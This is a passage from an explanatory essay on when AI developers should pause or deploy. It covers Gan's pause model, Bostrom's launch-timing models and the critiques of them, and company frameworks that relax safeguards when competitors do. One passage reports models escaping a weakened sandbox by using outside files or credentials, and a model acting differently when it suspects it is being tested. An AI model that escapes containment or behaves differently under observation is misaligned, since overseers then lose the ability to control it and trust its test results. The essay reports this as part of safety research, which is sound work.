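The series shows that Anthropic thought the risk had risen, but not by how much. In April the rating stayed at "very low" even though the company believed the risk had gone up. Anthropic later changed it to "low" because it was less certain after seeing how its models behaved in cybersecurity tests. A developer can't tell from the word "low" whether the risk is above or below a threshold of, say, 1 percent.

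Most other findings concern capability thresholds. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to deploy a model with High capability only when it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A panel of company leaders reviews the evidence and judges the remaining risk.

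OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes estimating the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Publishing such estimates with each release, even as wide ranges, would let outsiders compare them with the danger of waiting.

A yes-or-no finding can also hide how close a model is to a threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's research. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, it said this had not happened. thezvi pointed to an estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95 percent interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and noted that 32 of 100 versions of the calculation reached 2 or more. The day after the release, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

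### How Gan models a pause

A developer with a good estimate of today's risk would still need to know how much safer the AI will be after a month's wait. Gan approaches this question by modeling a pause in AI development. The modeled period starts when an AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when one outperforms top human experts at almost all cognitive tasks. The catastrophe in his model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

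The model applies the distinction between state and step risk to AI development. State hazard comes from operating the current model. Step hazard comes from training a more capable one, and it depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces both:

monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × pace of progress) × share of danger that safety knowledge has not removed

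Pausing stops the step hazard for as long as the pause lasts, but the state hazard continues because the existing models keep running. The knowledge gained during the pause then reduces the hazard at every later stage. Another month of pause therefore lowers total risk if

knowledge gained in the month × hazard still ahead > hazard from standing still for the month

When the risks are small, this is almost the same as Binder's condition. Binder's s corresponds to the knowledge gained, r to the hazard ahead, and h to the hazard from waiting.

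Gan sets the model's parameters using a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's forecasts. At full speed, development takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The monthly hazards add up to 1.386, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^−1.386, or 25 percent. A month of safety research at the usual level, which uses 5 percent of the company's computing power, reduces all later hazard by 8.3 percent.

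A one-month pause at the start removes about 0.119 of the 1.386 cumulative hazard and adds only 0.002, because early models are not very dangerous to run. This lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent. A 12-month pause at the start lowers it to 15 percent if the company also moves its computing power from capability research to safety research. After the pause, the company develops AI at the original pace and reaches each milestone a year late.

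The benefit of pausing shrinks as development continues. At the usual level of safety research, a pause stops reducing total danger at about month 16. By Gan's formulas, about two-thirds of the total danger is still ahead at that point, but the models already running are about 35 times as dangerous as those at the start. A month's pause then adds as much danger as the research removes. Gan assumes that the company keeps operating its best model during the pause. If the company also restricted or withdrew that model, the state hazard would fall and pausing would remain worthwhile until later in development.

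### Why waiting without safety work buys nothing

The passage of time alone does not lower risk in Gan's model. The next table compares 12-month pauses, all taken at the start, that differ only in how much the company learns. The 76 and 57 percent figures come from applying his formula to cases for which he gives no total.

| What the company does during the pause | Speed of safety learning | Risk of catastrophe | When pausing stops paying |
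|---|---|---|---|
| Learns nothing | 0 | 76% | It never pays |
| Uses all its computing power to serve customers | 0.5 | 57% | Month 14.8 |
| Continues safety research at the usual level | 1 | 40% | Month 15.9 |
| Moves capability research into safety | 2.16 | 15% | Month 16.7 |

If the company learns nothing, the pause slightly increases the risk, because the existing models run for another year. The risk still falls when all the computing power goes to customers, but only because Gan assumes that half of normal safety learning, such as what a company learns from watching its models in use, needs no dedicated computing power. He also assumes diminishing returns, so increasing safety's share of computing power from 5 to 55 percent only slightly more than doubles the speed of learning.

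If safety research makes no progress, slowing development can be worse than pausing it. Gan examines a proposal to limit capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power, so that development would take 30 months. If safety research achieved nothing, this would raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company would spend longer operating dangerous models.

The calculations in the table assume that the company resumes at its original pace. If its computing power instead keeps growing during the pause and it uses all the extra power to catch up, it passes through the most dangerous levels faster. An early 12-month pause then lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if safety research yields nothing. This result assumes that each advance is equally dangerous at any speed. If hurried advances are more dangerous, catching up could cancel this reduction or increase the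 overall risk.

The same reasoning applies when a company delays releasing a finished model. If its staff use the delay to strengthen filters, test the model and correct its behavior, the deployment risk falls. If they move on to the next product, s is close to zero and the public is exposed to the baseline hazard for longer. Outsiders can sometimes reduce the risk during the delay, for instance by repairing software that the model could attack, but the developer should count on such help only if outsiders would actually provide it.

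### Where the scenario's numbers come from

The inputs to Gan's scenario are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. The project supplied the 18 months and the 75 percent. It also judged that the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treated this system as a 12-month pause with the usual level of safety research, and set the productivity of that research so that the result would be 40 percent. The 40 percent in the table is therefore an input, and Gan extrapolated the 15 percent from it using his assumption about how learning speeds up with more computing power.

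Other forecasters put the overall danger much lower. Gan cites one estimate of a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. If the full-speed risk were 25 percent, the same 12-month pause would lower it to about 3 percent. The months in the table's last column would not change, because the danger ahead and the danger of waiting would shrink by the same proportion.

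The lower figures matter much more once we add dangers from outside AI, which Gan leaves out. Suppose advanced AI would remove some other hazard, such as pandemics, so that each month of pause prolongs it. At the start of the 75 percent scenario, with the usual level of safety research, a one-month pause would still lower the total risk unless that hazard exceeded about 11 percent a month. The limit falls to about 2.4 percent a month if the full-speed risk is 25 percent, and to about 0.4 percent if it is 5 percent. All three limits are far above forecasters' annual estimates for non-AI catastrophes, so this scenario favors an early pause over a wide range of views about AI risk. But the conclusion depends on safety research being about as productive as Gan assumes.

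### The productivity of safety research

As Gan points out, nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. Binder assumed that deployment risk falls by 10 percent a year, while McAleese's guess amounts to about 2 percent and Gan's fitted rate to about 64 percent. With a baseline hazard of 1 percent a year, Binder's threshold would be about a third at McAleese's rate and about 1 percent at Gan's.

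The risk left after a pause is just as sensitive to the assumed productivity of research. Under Gan's assumptions, a 12-month pause leaves a risk of 15 percent. With the full-speed risk still at 75 percent, the same pause would leave about 38 percent if research were half as productive, and about 2 percent if it were twice as productive.

If safety research is unproductive, it can be impossible to meet both a safety limit and a deadline. Gan considers capping the combined hazard from three leading companies at about 5 percent a month while allowing no milestone to arrive more than a year late, so that a rival does not take the lead. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. Reducing the hazard that far takes almost six halvings. Each takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, so the total is about 17 months, and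 the deadline leaves 30. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes, no plan can satisfy both rules. In his simulations, a company that slowed down just enough to stay under the cap would finish a year late at the assumed productivity, 25 months late at half of it, and 52 months late at a quarter.

Research may also become more productive during development, as Bostrom expects. Researchers would then learn more from a later pause, but the earlier stages would be left unprotected. In Gan's scenario, pausing at the start is still best even if research productivity triples by the end of development. If half of early safety knowledge also becomes obsolete as models advance, the best time to pause moves to about month 9, but waiting until then lowers the final risk by only three percentage points more than pausing immediately.

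Companies already collect some data that could help measure productivity. Anthropic tested several models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that a model is not supposed to leave. Most could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. The fall from 21 to 3.1 percent took about ten weeks. At Gan's fitted rate, an equal reduction in hazard would take about 22 months.

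That does not mean safety research is ten times as productive as Gan assumes, because the test covers one kind of behavior, and developers can often train a model to stop a particular behavior without making it safer in general. Mythos 5.2 also suspected it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes its behavior outside tests harder to predict. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

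Better measurements would need tests that developers keep out of training. One team could train hidden flaws into a model and ask another team to find them, then repeat the exercise after six months of research. Anthropic has already trained models to misbehave in order to study them, so planting such flaws is feasible. For misuse, a company could record how many hours skilled testers need to break each version's safeguards. It could also apply this year's safety methods unchanged to next year's model to learn how much of the knowledge carries over. In each case, experts would still have to judge how much a lower failure rate in tests reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

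These measurements would also need to account for growth in capability, because safety research can lower the risk from any given model while each new release is still riskier than the last. In April, Anthropic wrote that it would have to make faster progress on mitigations to keep risks low, because its models were becoming more capable.

HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that Anthropic delayed training its next generation of models to work on safety. The company postponed the start by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of employees from developing models to security, monitoring and safeguards. At Gan's fitted rate, six weeks of research would remove about 11 percent of later hazard, or about 23 percent if the computing power used for capability research also went to safety. The company said it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress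 by January.

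## Whose losses count, and how that moves the threshold

Forecasters' estimates of the risk of human extinction and similar catastrophes range from about 0.01 to 0.2 percent a year. The average person's annual risk of dying from any cause is much higher. A developer that counts every ordinary death during a delay as a loss, and believes its system could prevent most of them, can justify a far higher deployment risk than one that counts only threats to humanity as a whole. Bostrom makes the fullest case for counting ordinary deaths in his 2026 paper on superintelligence, where he considers only what would be best for people alive today.

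### Launching now or never

In the surgery comparison, the heart patient stands for everyone now alive. Most of them will die of disease or old age within a few decades, and Bostrom expects that a superintelligence with the right goals could cure diseases and reverse aging. The patient's choice depends on the risk of the operation, the prospect of a better surgeon, how much he values distant years and how much better he would feel afterward. The simplest version of the argument includes only the risk.

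World life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so an average person has roughly 40 years left. After a successful launch, Bostrom assumes, everyone would have the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 percent a year. At that constant rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). If the launch kills everyone with probability r, it raises life expectancy when

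(1 − r) × 1,400 > 40

which means that r must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. If life afterward were also twice as good, the limits would rise to 98.6 and 66.7 percent.

This test compares launching now with never launching, so it can't show that launching now is better than waiting. The high limit also applies only to a capability that would prevent most ordinary deaths, and a model that finds software flaws wouldn't do that.

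### How long to wait for safety

To find the best date, Bostrom assumes that an average person has a constant 2.5 percent risk of dying each year before the launch (1/40) and about 0.07 percent afterward. The risk that the launch kills everyone falls at a steady proportional rate, s. Waiting raises life expectancy until that risk falls to

r = (h − h₁) / (h + s)

where h is the yearly risk of death before the launch and h₁ is the risk after it. This is almost the same as Binder's threshold, with ordinary death as the hazard. If deployment risk falls by 10 percent a year, the threshold is about 19 percent.

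The table gives some of the waiting times that maximize life expectancy.

| Yearly fall in deployment risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
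| 99% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

As in Binder's model, very slow and very fast safety progress both favor an earlier launch than moderate progress does. With an initial risk of 50 percent that falls by only 1 percent a year, the threshold for launching is about 69 percent. The risk is already below that, and people would die during a wait that achieved little. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, waiting is worthwhile, but it takes 9.4 years to reach the threshold of 19 percent. If the risk falls by 90 percent a year, the threshold is only about 1 percent, but the risk reaches it in 1.7 years.

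The launch date that maximizes life expectancy can still carry a large risk of extinction. In the 9.4-year case, the launch has a 19 percent chance of killing everyone. In the same model, waiting 20 years instead would cut that risk by two-thirds, to 6 percent, and lower average life expectancy by about a tenth, from about 910 years to about 813. Someone who wanted only to maximize expected lifespan would not wait that long, but many other people would.

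The constant 2.5 percent death rate also exaggerates the harm from a short wait. It gives the right average lifespan, but it treats people as equally likely to die each year, when most of the risk comes in old age. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. At that rate, with deployment risk falling by 10 percent a year, the threshold drops from 19 to about 6 percent. If the initial risk is 20 percent, the best wait rises from 8 months to about 11 years. The correct wait is somewhat shorter, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

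### Discounting, quality of life and caution

People may care less about the distant future than about the next few decades. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, 1,400 years of life expectancy are worth about 33 years today, and 40 years are worth about 18. This lowers the limit in the now-or-never test from 97 to 44 percent. The next table shows how discounting and two further assumptions change Bostrom's waiting times.

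| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | Launch at once |
| 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good after launch | Launch at once | 6.7 years | Launch at once |
| As above, with extra years worth less in a longer life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

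A better life after launch makes waiting less attractive. If life would be much better, discounting also favors an earlier launch, because impatient people dislike waiting for the improvement. But with 3 percent discounting and a deployment risk that falls by 10 percent a year, even an infinitely good outcome would not justify launching immediately if the risk were above about 34 percent. A developer that cared only about reaching that outcome would still wait as long as delay improved its chances.

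The last row accounts for aversion to risk. As Bostrom notes, few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. He therefore counts an extra year as worth less to someone who would already live for centuries, using a rate of decline from health economics studies. This lengthens the waits, but usually by less than two years when safety is improving by 10 percent a year or more.

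### A short pause once the capability exists

Those models assume that developers could launch a superintelligence today. In a fuller version, they must first build it. Safety research then speeds up because researchers can study the finished system. In one of Bostrom's schedules, the risk falls at 70 percent a year for about four months, at 25 percent for the next year, at 5 percent for five years and at 2 percent after that. The risk therefore falls by roughly half in the first 1.3 years, and by less than a quarter of what remains over the following five.

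If the system already exists, the best pause on this schedule is 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5 percent, 1.3 years for 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years for 80 percent. Each pause ends just as safety progress slows. If developers could also shorten a ten-year path to the capability, the best plan with a 20 percent risk would be to reach it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In Gan's scenario, pausing at the start is better, because early safety research reduces the danger of every later stage of development.

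Bostrom also considers a world that becomes more dangerous when the capability arrives, for instance because weaker AI systems have made biological weapons easier to produce. If the ordinary death rate doubles, the best pause falls from 1.3 years to 6.6 months for an initial risk of 20 percent, and from 6.3 years to 2.6 years for an initial risk of 80 percent.

Medical progress would have the opposite effect. If the death rate before launch fell to the level expected afterward, the best pause for an 80 percent risk would be 18 years, or about 34 with a 1.5 percent discount rate. Critics have complained that the paper gives no probability for such progress. This criticism is fair because each death that ordinary medicine prevents is one that a superintelligence can no longer prevent, so deployment would remove a smaller share of the hazard.

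Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when a leading developer uses its own lead to work on safety, since the pause ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months, enough for the first stage of his schedule and little of the second. He worries more about government-imposed pauses. Work could move to less careful developers or to the military, or a temporary ban could become permanent. Computing hardware could also keep improving during a pause, making AI progress more abrupt when the pause ended.

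### The old, the young and the worst off

No single launch date is best for everyone alive. Under the model's assumptions, someone with ten years left has a 10 percent risk of dying each year. If safety improves by 10 percent a year, that person should want a launch as soon as the deployment risk falls below about 48 percent. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a launch, and would gain almost no protection if the launch came a few years earlier.

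People who are poor or ill also have less to lose and more to gain from a launch. The best launch date therefore tends to be earlier under a prioritarian view, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worst off. Bostrom reports that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average despite being younger, so their age does not favor waiting.

The result depends on who counts as badly off. Some people think a life is more or less complete at about seventy. On this "full cup" view, the young have the stronger claim, because a failed launch could deprive them of years that the old have already had, so the best wait would be much longer. Bostrom rejects the view because people often dislike the prospect of old age for reasons such as illness and loneliness, which a superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds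 would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

### Counting future generations

Deaths during a delay do not end humanity, but a launch that kills everyone would also prevent all future generations from existing. Bostrom leaves future generations out of his 2026 analysis, though much of his earlier work concerned them. He notes that his 2003 paper on delayed technology showed that even very long delays could in theory be best for humanity's whole future if they reduced existential risk.

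The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, cites a conservative estimate by Bostrom that 10 million billion people could yet live on Earth. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save 10 billion lives in expectation, about as many people as die in 160 years at today's rate. Decision theorists disagree about whether to trust calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous numbers. Häggström considers it an impractical detour to bring future generations into arguments about AI, because he thinks AI could kill people alive today.

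Delay is still risky on this view, because another disaster could end humanity first. Binder's rule applies again, but the hazard now includes only such disasters. The table compares the two views for a deployment risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, assuming successful deployment would remove all or nearly all of the hazard.

| Hazard counted | Yearly rate | Highest acceptable deployment risk | Best wait |
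|---|---|---|---|
| Death of existing people, Bostrom's assumption | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |
| Death of existing people, current death rate | 0.8% | 6% | 11 years |
| Existential catastrophe, Ord's estimate | 0.18% | 1.8% | 23 years |
| Extinction, median specialist | 0.08% | 0.8% | 31 years |
| Extinction, median superforecaster | 0.013% | 0.13% | 48 years |

Giving even modest weight to future generations lengthens the best wait. Suppose humanity's entire future after the people now alive counts for only as much as the 1,400 years each of them might gain. In the case where a 50 percent risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait grows from 9.4 to about 17 years, and the risk at launch falls from 19 to about 8 percent.

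### Economic growth against extinction

In the economist Jones's 2024 model, society chooses how long to run AI, trading the risk of extinction against rising incomes. Bostrom reports that the best choice depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra income falls as incomes rise. Society can accept far more risk if AI also reduces mortality.

How long a risky AI is worth running depends on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI makes incomes grow by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, and that life at today's income is worth seven times as much as the first doubling of income. If every later doubling is worth as much as the first, the best plan is to run AI for about 50 years and then stop, with a total extinction risk of about 40 percent. If each doubling is worth half as much as the one before,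 the best plan is to stop after about nine years, with a total risk of about 9 percent.

People who are already rich gain little from more income but may still value extra years of life highly. Longer lives are therefore much of the justification for large risks in both Jones's model and Bostrom's. Houlden's 2024 extension of Jones's model, corrected in 2025, adds the economic growth that would happen without AI and the safety progress that a pause or more investment could bring. Both additions make running AI less urgent.

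### Is it reasonable to count only existing people?

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticizes Bostrom's decision to analyze only the interests of people alive today. He argues that policymakers may take Bostrom's paper as support for rushing ahead, while Bostrom can always answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies.

In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he would not argue that this view is correct, but he thinks it may be part of a more plausible one, and that it helps to study the parts of a complicated problem separately. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. His critics answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out.

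The critics are right that this difference matters, because adding even a modest concern for humanity's survival nearly doubled the wait in the example above. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but readers who remember only the surgery comparison may not realize how much the result depends on whose losses he counted.

Häggström also objects that the models measure well-being and mostly ignore what people want. He suspects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. Many also want their children to outlive them. Bostrom answers that people love their parents as well as their children, so concern for relatives may roughly cancel out. That may be true among the living, but a wish for humanity to continue has no counterpart that favors deploying sooner.

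### The 97 percent figure

One reader pointed out that deployment risk, in the paper, can mean the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. The simple test would then favor a launch certain to kill 97 percent of people, as long as the survivors could each expect to live 1,400 years. Most people would find such a launch monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about humanity's future should prefer it to a 97 percent chance of killing everyone, because the survivors could have descendants.

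Bostrom replied that the test shows only that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97 percent, under the stated assumptions. He said it could be highly misleading to say the test shows a 97 percent risk to be acceptable. The test leaves out fairness between people and the declining value of extra years, so he built further models. He also thinks there may be a moral difference between killing people at random and allowing a technology to go ahead, even if the expected outcomes are the same.

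This answers the complaint about 97 percent, but the fuller models also lead to launches at high risk. In the version that includes discounting, a better life after launch, and declining value for extra years, a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year leads to a launch when it reaches about 21 percent. If it falls by only 1 percent a year, the launch comes at about 48 percent.

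### Would the launch ever come?

Another reader suspected that the model would recommend delay forever. If living people always have about 40 years left on average, a planner who decides to wait three years should make the same decision every year after that.

In the basic model, this is a mistake. The threshold depends on the death rate and the speed of safety progress, neither of which changes over time. The deployment risk falls during each year of waiting, so a planner who expected to wait 9.4 years has 8.4 left after the first. The wait would stay the same only if the expected safety progress did not happen.

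Real decision-makers could still delay indefinitely. Bostrom suggests that they might lose their nerve each time the launch date arrived, or that the people in charge might always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent such delays unless one developer or an international body controlled the timing.

### Consent

Nobody could opt out of the launch of a superintelligence the way a heart patient can refuse surgery. Häggström complains that Bostrom says "not a word about consent" and calls the omission elitist. Bostrom answered a similar criticism by saying that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it, just as a doctor can explain the risks to a patient who then decides. He also expects the actual decision to come from a process that is not fully legitimate, so the useful question may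 be how various people would want to influence it.

That is a fair defense of doing the calculation. But as with geoengineering, a better average doesn't give anyone the authority to benefit some people by imposing losses on others, such as a 20-year-old who would have preferred to wait.

Medical consent is hard to apply to risks that affect many people. Häggström explains that giving every person a veto would in effect prohibit any project that affects large numbers of people. But under any weaker rule, some people face a risk they have refused, and Hansson, whom he cites, thinks it inappropriate to call that informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom, he proposes that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds a superintelligence.

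He applies the same reasoning to ordinary AI models, comparing the companies that release them to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes. The jump has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers first, whereas AI companies have not asked the public.

Even if the public did agree to a risk, developers would need to know what the agreement covered. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 percent risk of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against treating such a figure as the limit for each release, because after 35 releases at 2 percent each, extinction would be more likely than not. People who accepted a 2 percent risk from AI as a whole would not have agreed to that much risk.

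## Company policies that tie safeguards to competitors

A limit on the total risk from AI would have to cover every developer, but each company writes its own safety framework, which sets out the safeguards each capability requires. Under several of these frameworks, the safeguards can depend on what competitors have released. For example, a company may relax its safeguards if a rival's model can already help people build weapons and has weak safeguards.

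Companies make this comparison using marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a stated baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the London research group GovAI, reports that 13 organizations had published frameworks in October 2025. At least six of them referred to marginal risk relative to competitors, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

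Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure but find this use of it unusual. An aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulators require a new system to be no more dangerous than the current state of the art, so their standard rises as the best systems improve and can't fall to match a careless competitor.

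### What the frameworks allow

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, added a clause that lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the situation has changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

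OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival is a weak limit. If the rival's safeguards fail against half of all attackers, OpenAI's failure rate could rise from 2 percent to 40 percent without breaking the promise. Most of the limit on weakening safeguards must therefore come from the condition on overall risk.

Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Version 3.0, released in September 2025, removed that sentence but still let the company adjust its security levels if a model was not meaningfully different in capability from publicly available models with weaker security. Security here means protecting a model's weights from theft. The comparison makes most sense there, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is no better than one anyone can download. Google DeepMind's *Frontier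 Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, replaced version 3.0 in April.

Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reached the risk threshold if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the threat scenario would not occur without that model. Read literally, this means that if two companies have equally dangerous models, neither model reaches the threshold, because neither is unique. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version, instead uses the test of whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which can be true of both. Meta still compares each new model with similar models, its own and other companies', to anticipate risks and decide which assessments and safeguards are relevant.

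| Framework | What the company compares | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | A rival's High or Critical model and its safeguards | Safeguards required in that area |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Its own share of industry-wide risk, and competitors' progress and safeguards | Whether it goes ahead or delays |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Publicly available models with weaker security | Protection against theft of the weights |
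| Meta, version 2 | Similar models, its own and others' | Expected risks and planned assessments |

### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe and AI would help to stop it. The company would do so only in consultation with government authorities.

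In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a much broader clause. Anthropic might now lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. The rationale was that the increase in risk attributable to Anthropic would be small. The clause no longer required an emergency or any prospect that AI would help to end one. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government to regulate.

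In the rest of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, ended that promise. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

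Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, describes the reason as a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve safety while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development, and careful ones could no longer do safety research. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

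Version 3.4 also contains commitments that depend on competitors and cover "highly capable" models, which can replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety measures, delaying if necessary.

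Neither commitment to delay applies if a rival is close behind and Anthropic cannot show that the rival is careful. With leads of only a few months, this may well be the usual case, and it is also when Anthropic would lose the most by delaying. This now matters in practice, because after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold that defines a highly capable model.

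Anthropic clarified in version 3.1, issued in April 2026, that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. Version 3.4 adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing even where no commitment requires it. But because neither statement promises a pause, outsiders have less to hold the company to. In Anthropic's defense, a strict promise does little good if the company would abandon it as soon as a careless rival caught up.

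Under the new policy, if Anthropic judges that the risk from AI across the industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly by its own small share of that risk, it must also report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the report must be approved by both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company. The 2024 clause had no procedure for approving such a comparison, but both approving bodies are still part of Anthropic's own governance.

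### The small-addition argument in the clauses

Most of these clauses rest on the argument that the company would add little to the risk a rival has already created. OpenAI reasons that its safeguards could reduce risk less after a rival's release. Google DeepMind wrote that higher security would have limited benefit in such a case, and Anthropic wrote in its 2024 clause that its own contribution to the risk would be small. None of these clauses requires the company to show that its model would protect anyone from the rival's.

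A rival's careless release raises the hazard, but under Binder's rule this justifies accepting deployment risk only if the company's own model would reduce that hazard. The clauses can therefore support the claim that strict safeguards have become less useful, but not the claim that relaxing them makes people safer.

Anthropic's 2023 exception, by contrast, rested on a risk-reduction argument, because it applied where AI would help to stop the catastrophe. Version 3.4 contains both this kind of argument and the small-addition argument. It defines marginal risk analysis as the argument that the risks from Anthropic's systems are relatively lower given the risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose. This is the small-addition argument. Its claim that a lone pause could leave the world less safe is a risk-reduction argument.

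Relaxing safeguards can reduce risk. A filter that blocks attackers may also block security staff who need the same help to repair their systems. Once attackers have an equally capable model without safeguards, the filter may mainly block defenders. A company could then argue that wider access would reduce risk, although it could also keep the filter for the public and exempt vetted defenders.

### Three things the company has to establish

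According to Williams and colleagues, a company making this comparison has to determine whether the rival's model has crossed the capability threshold, whether the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and whether relaxing its own would leave the total risk about the same. They note that the frameworks do not explain how companies would determine any of these.

Companies find it hard to judge the capability of even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution because it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. For a rival's model, a company may have only the rival's announcements, which can be incomplete or exaggerated. Government testing has since made rivals' open-weight models easier to judge, but results can differ between tests. Kimi K3 had some success on the simulated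 network but never gained full control in the browser test, so whether it has crossed a threshold depends on which test the threshold uses.

Safeguards are harder to observe than capabilities. A rival may keep some of them secret to stop attackers from working around them. A tester who sends dangerous requests can see what the model refuses, but may not learn whether the rival would later detect and close the account. Two companies can also stop the same number of attackers with different methods. Safeguards on an open-weight model are simple to assess, because anyone can remove them.

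To show that total risk would stay the same, a company needs to know what attackers would do. Williams and colleagues point out that attackers may not know about the riskier model, or may find it hard to switch to. Running an open model takes hardware and skill that customers of a closed model do not need.

In this invented example, 100 people a year want help with a serious attack, and two companies have equally capable models. One company's safeguards fail for 2 percent of attackers, and it is considering relaxing them so that they fail for 40 percent. The table shows how many attackers would get help from at least one model.

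| The rival's model | Attackers helped, strict safeguards | Attackers helped, relaxed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, and all 100 can use it | 100 | 100 |
| No safeguards, but only 60 can use it | 61 | 76 |
| Safeguards fail for half, and all 100 try both models | 51 | 70 |

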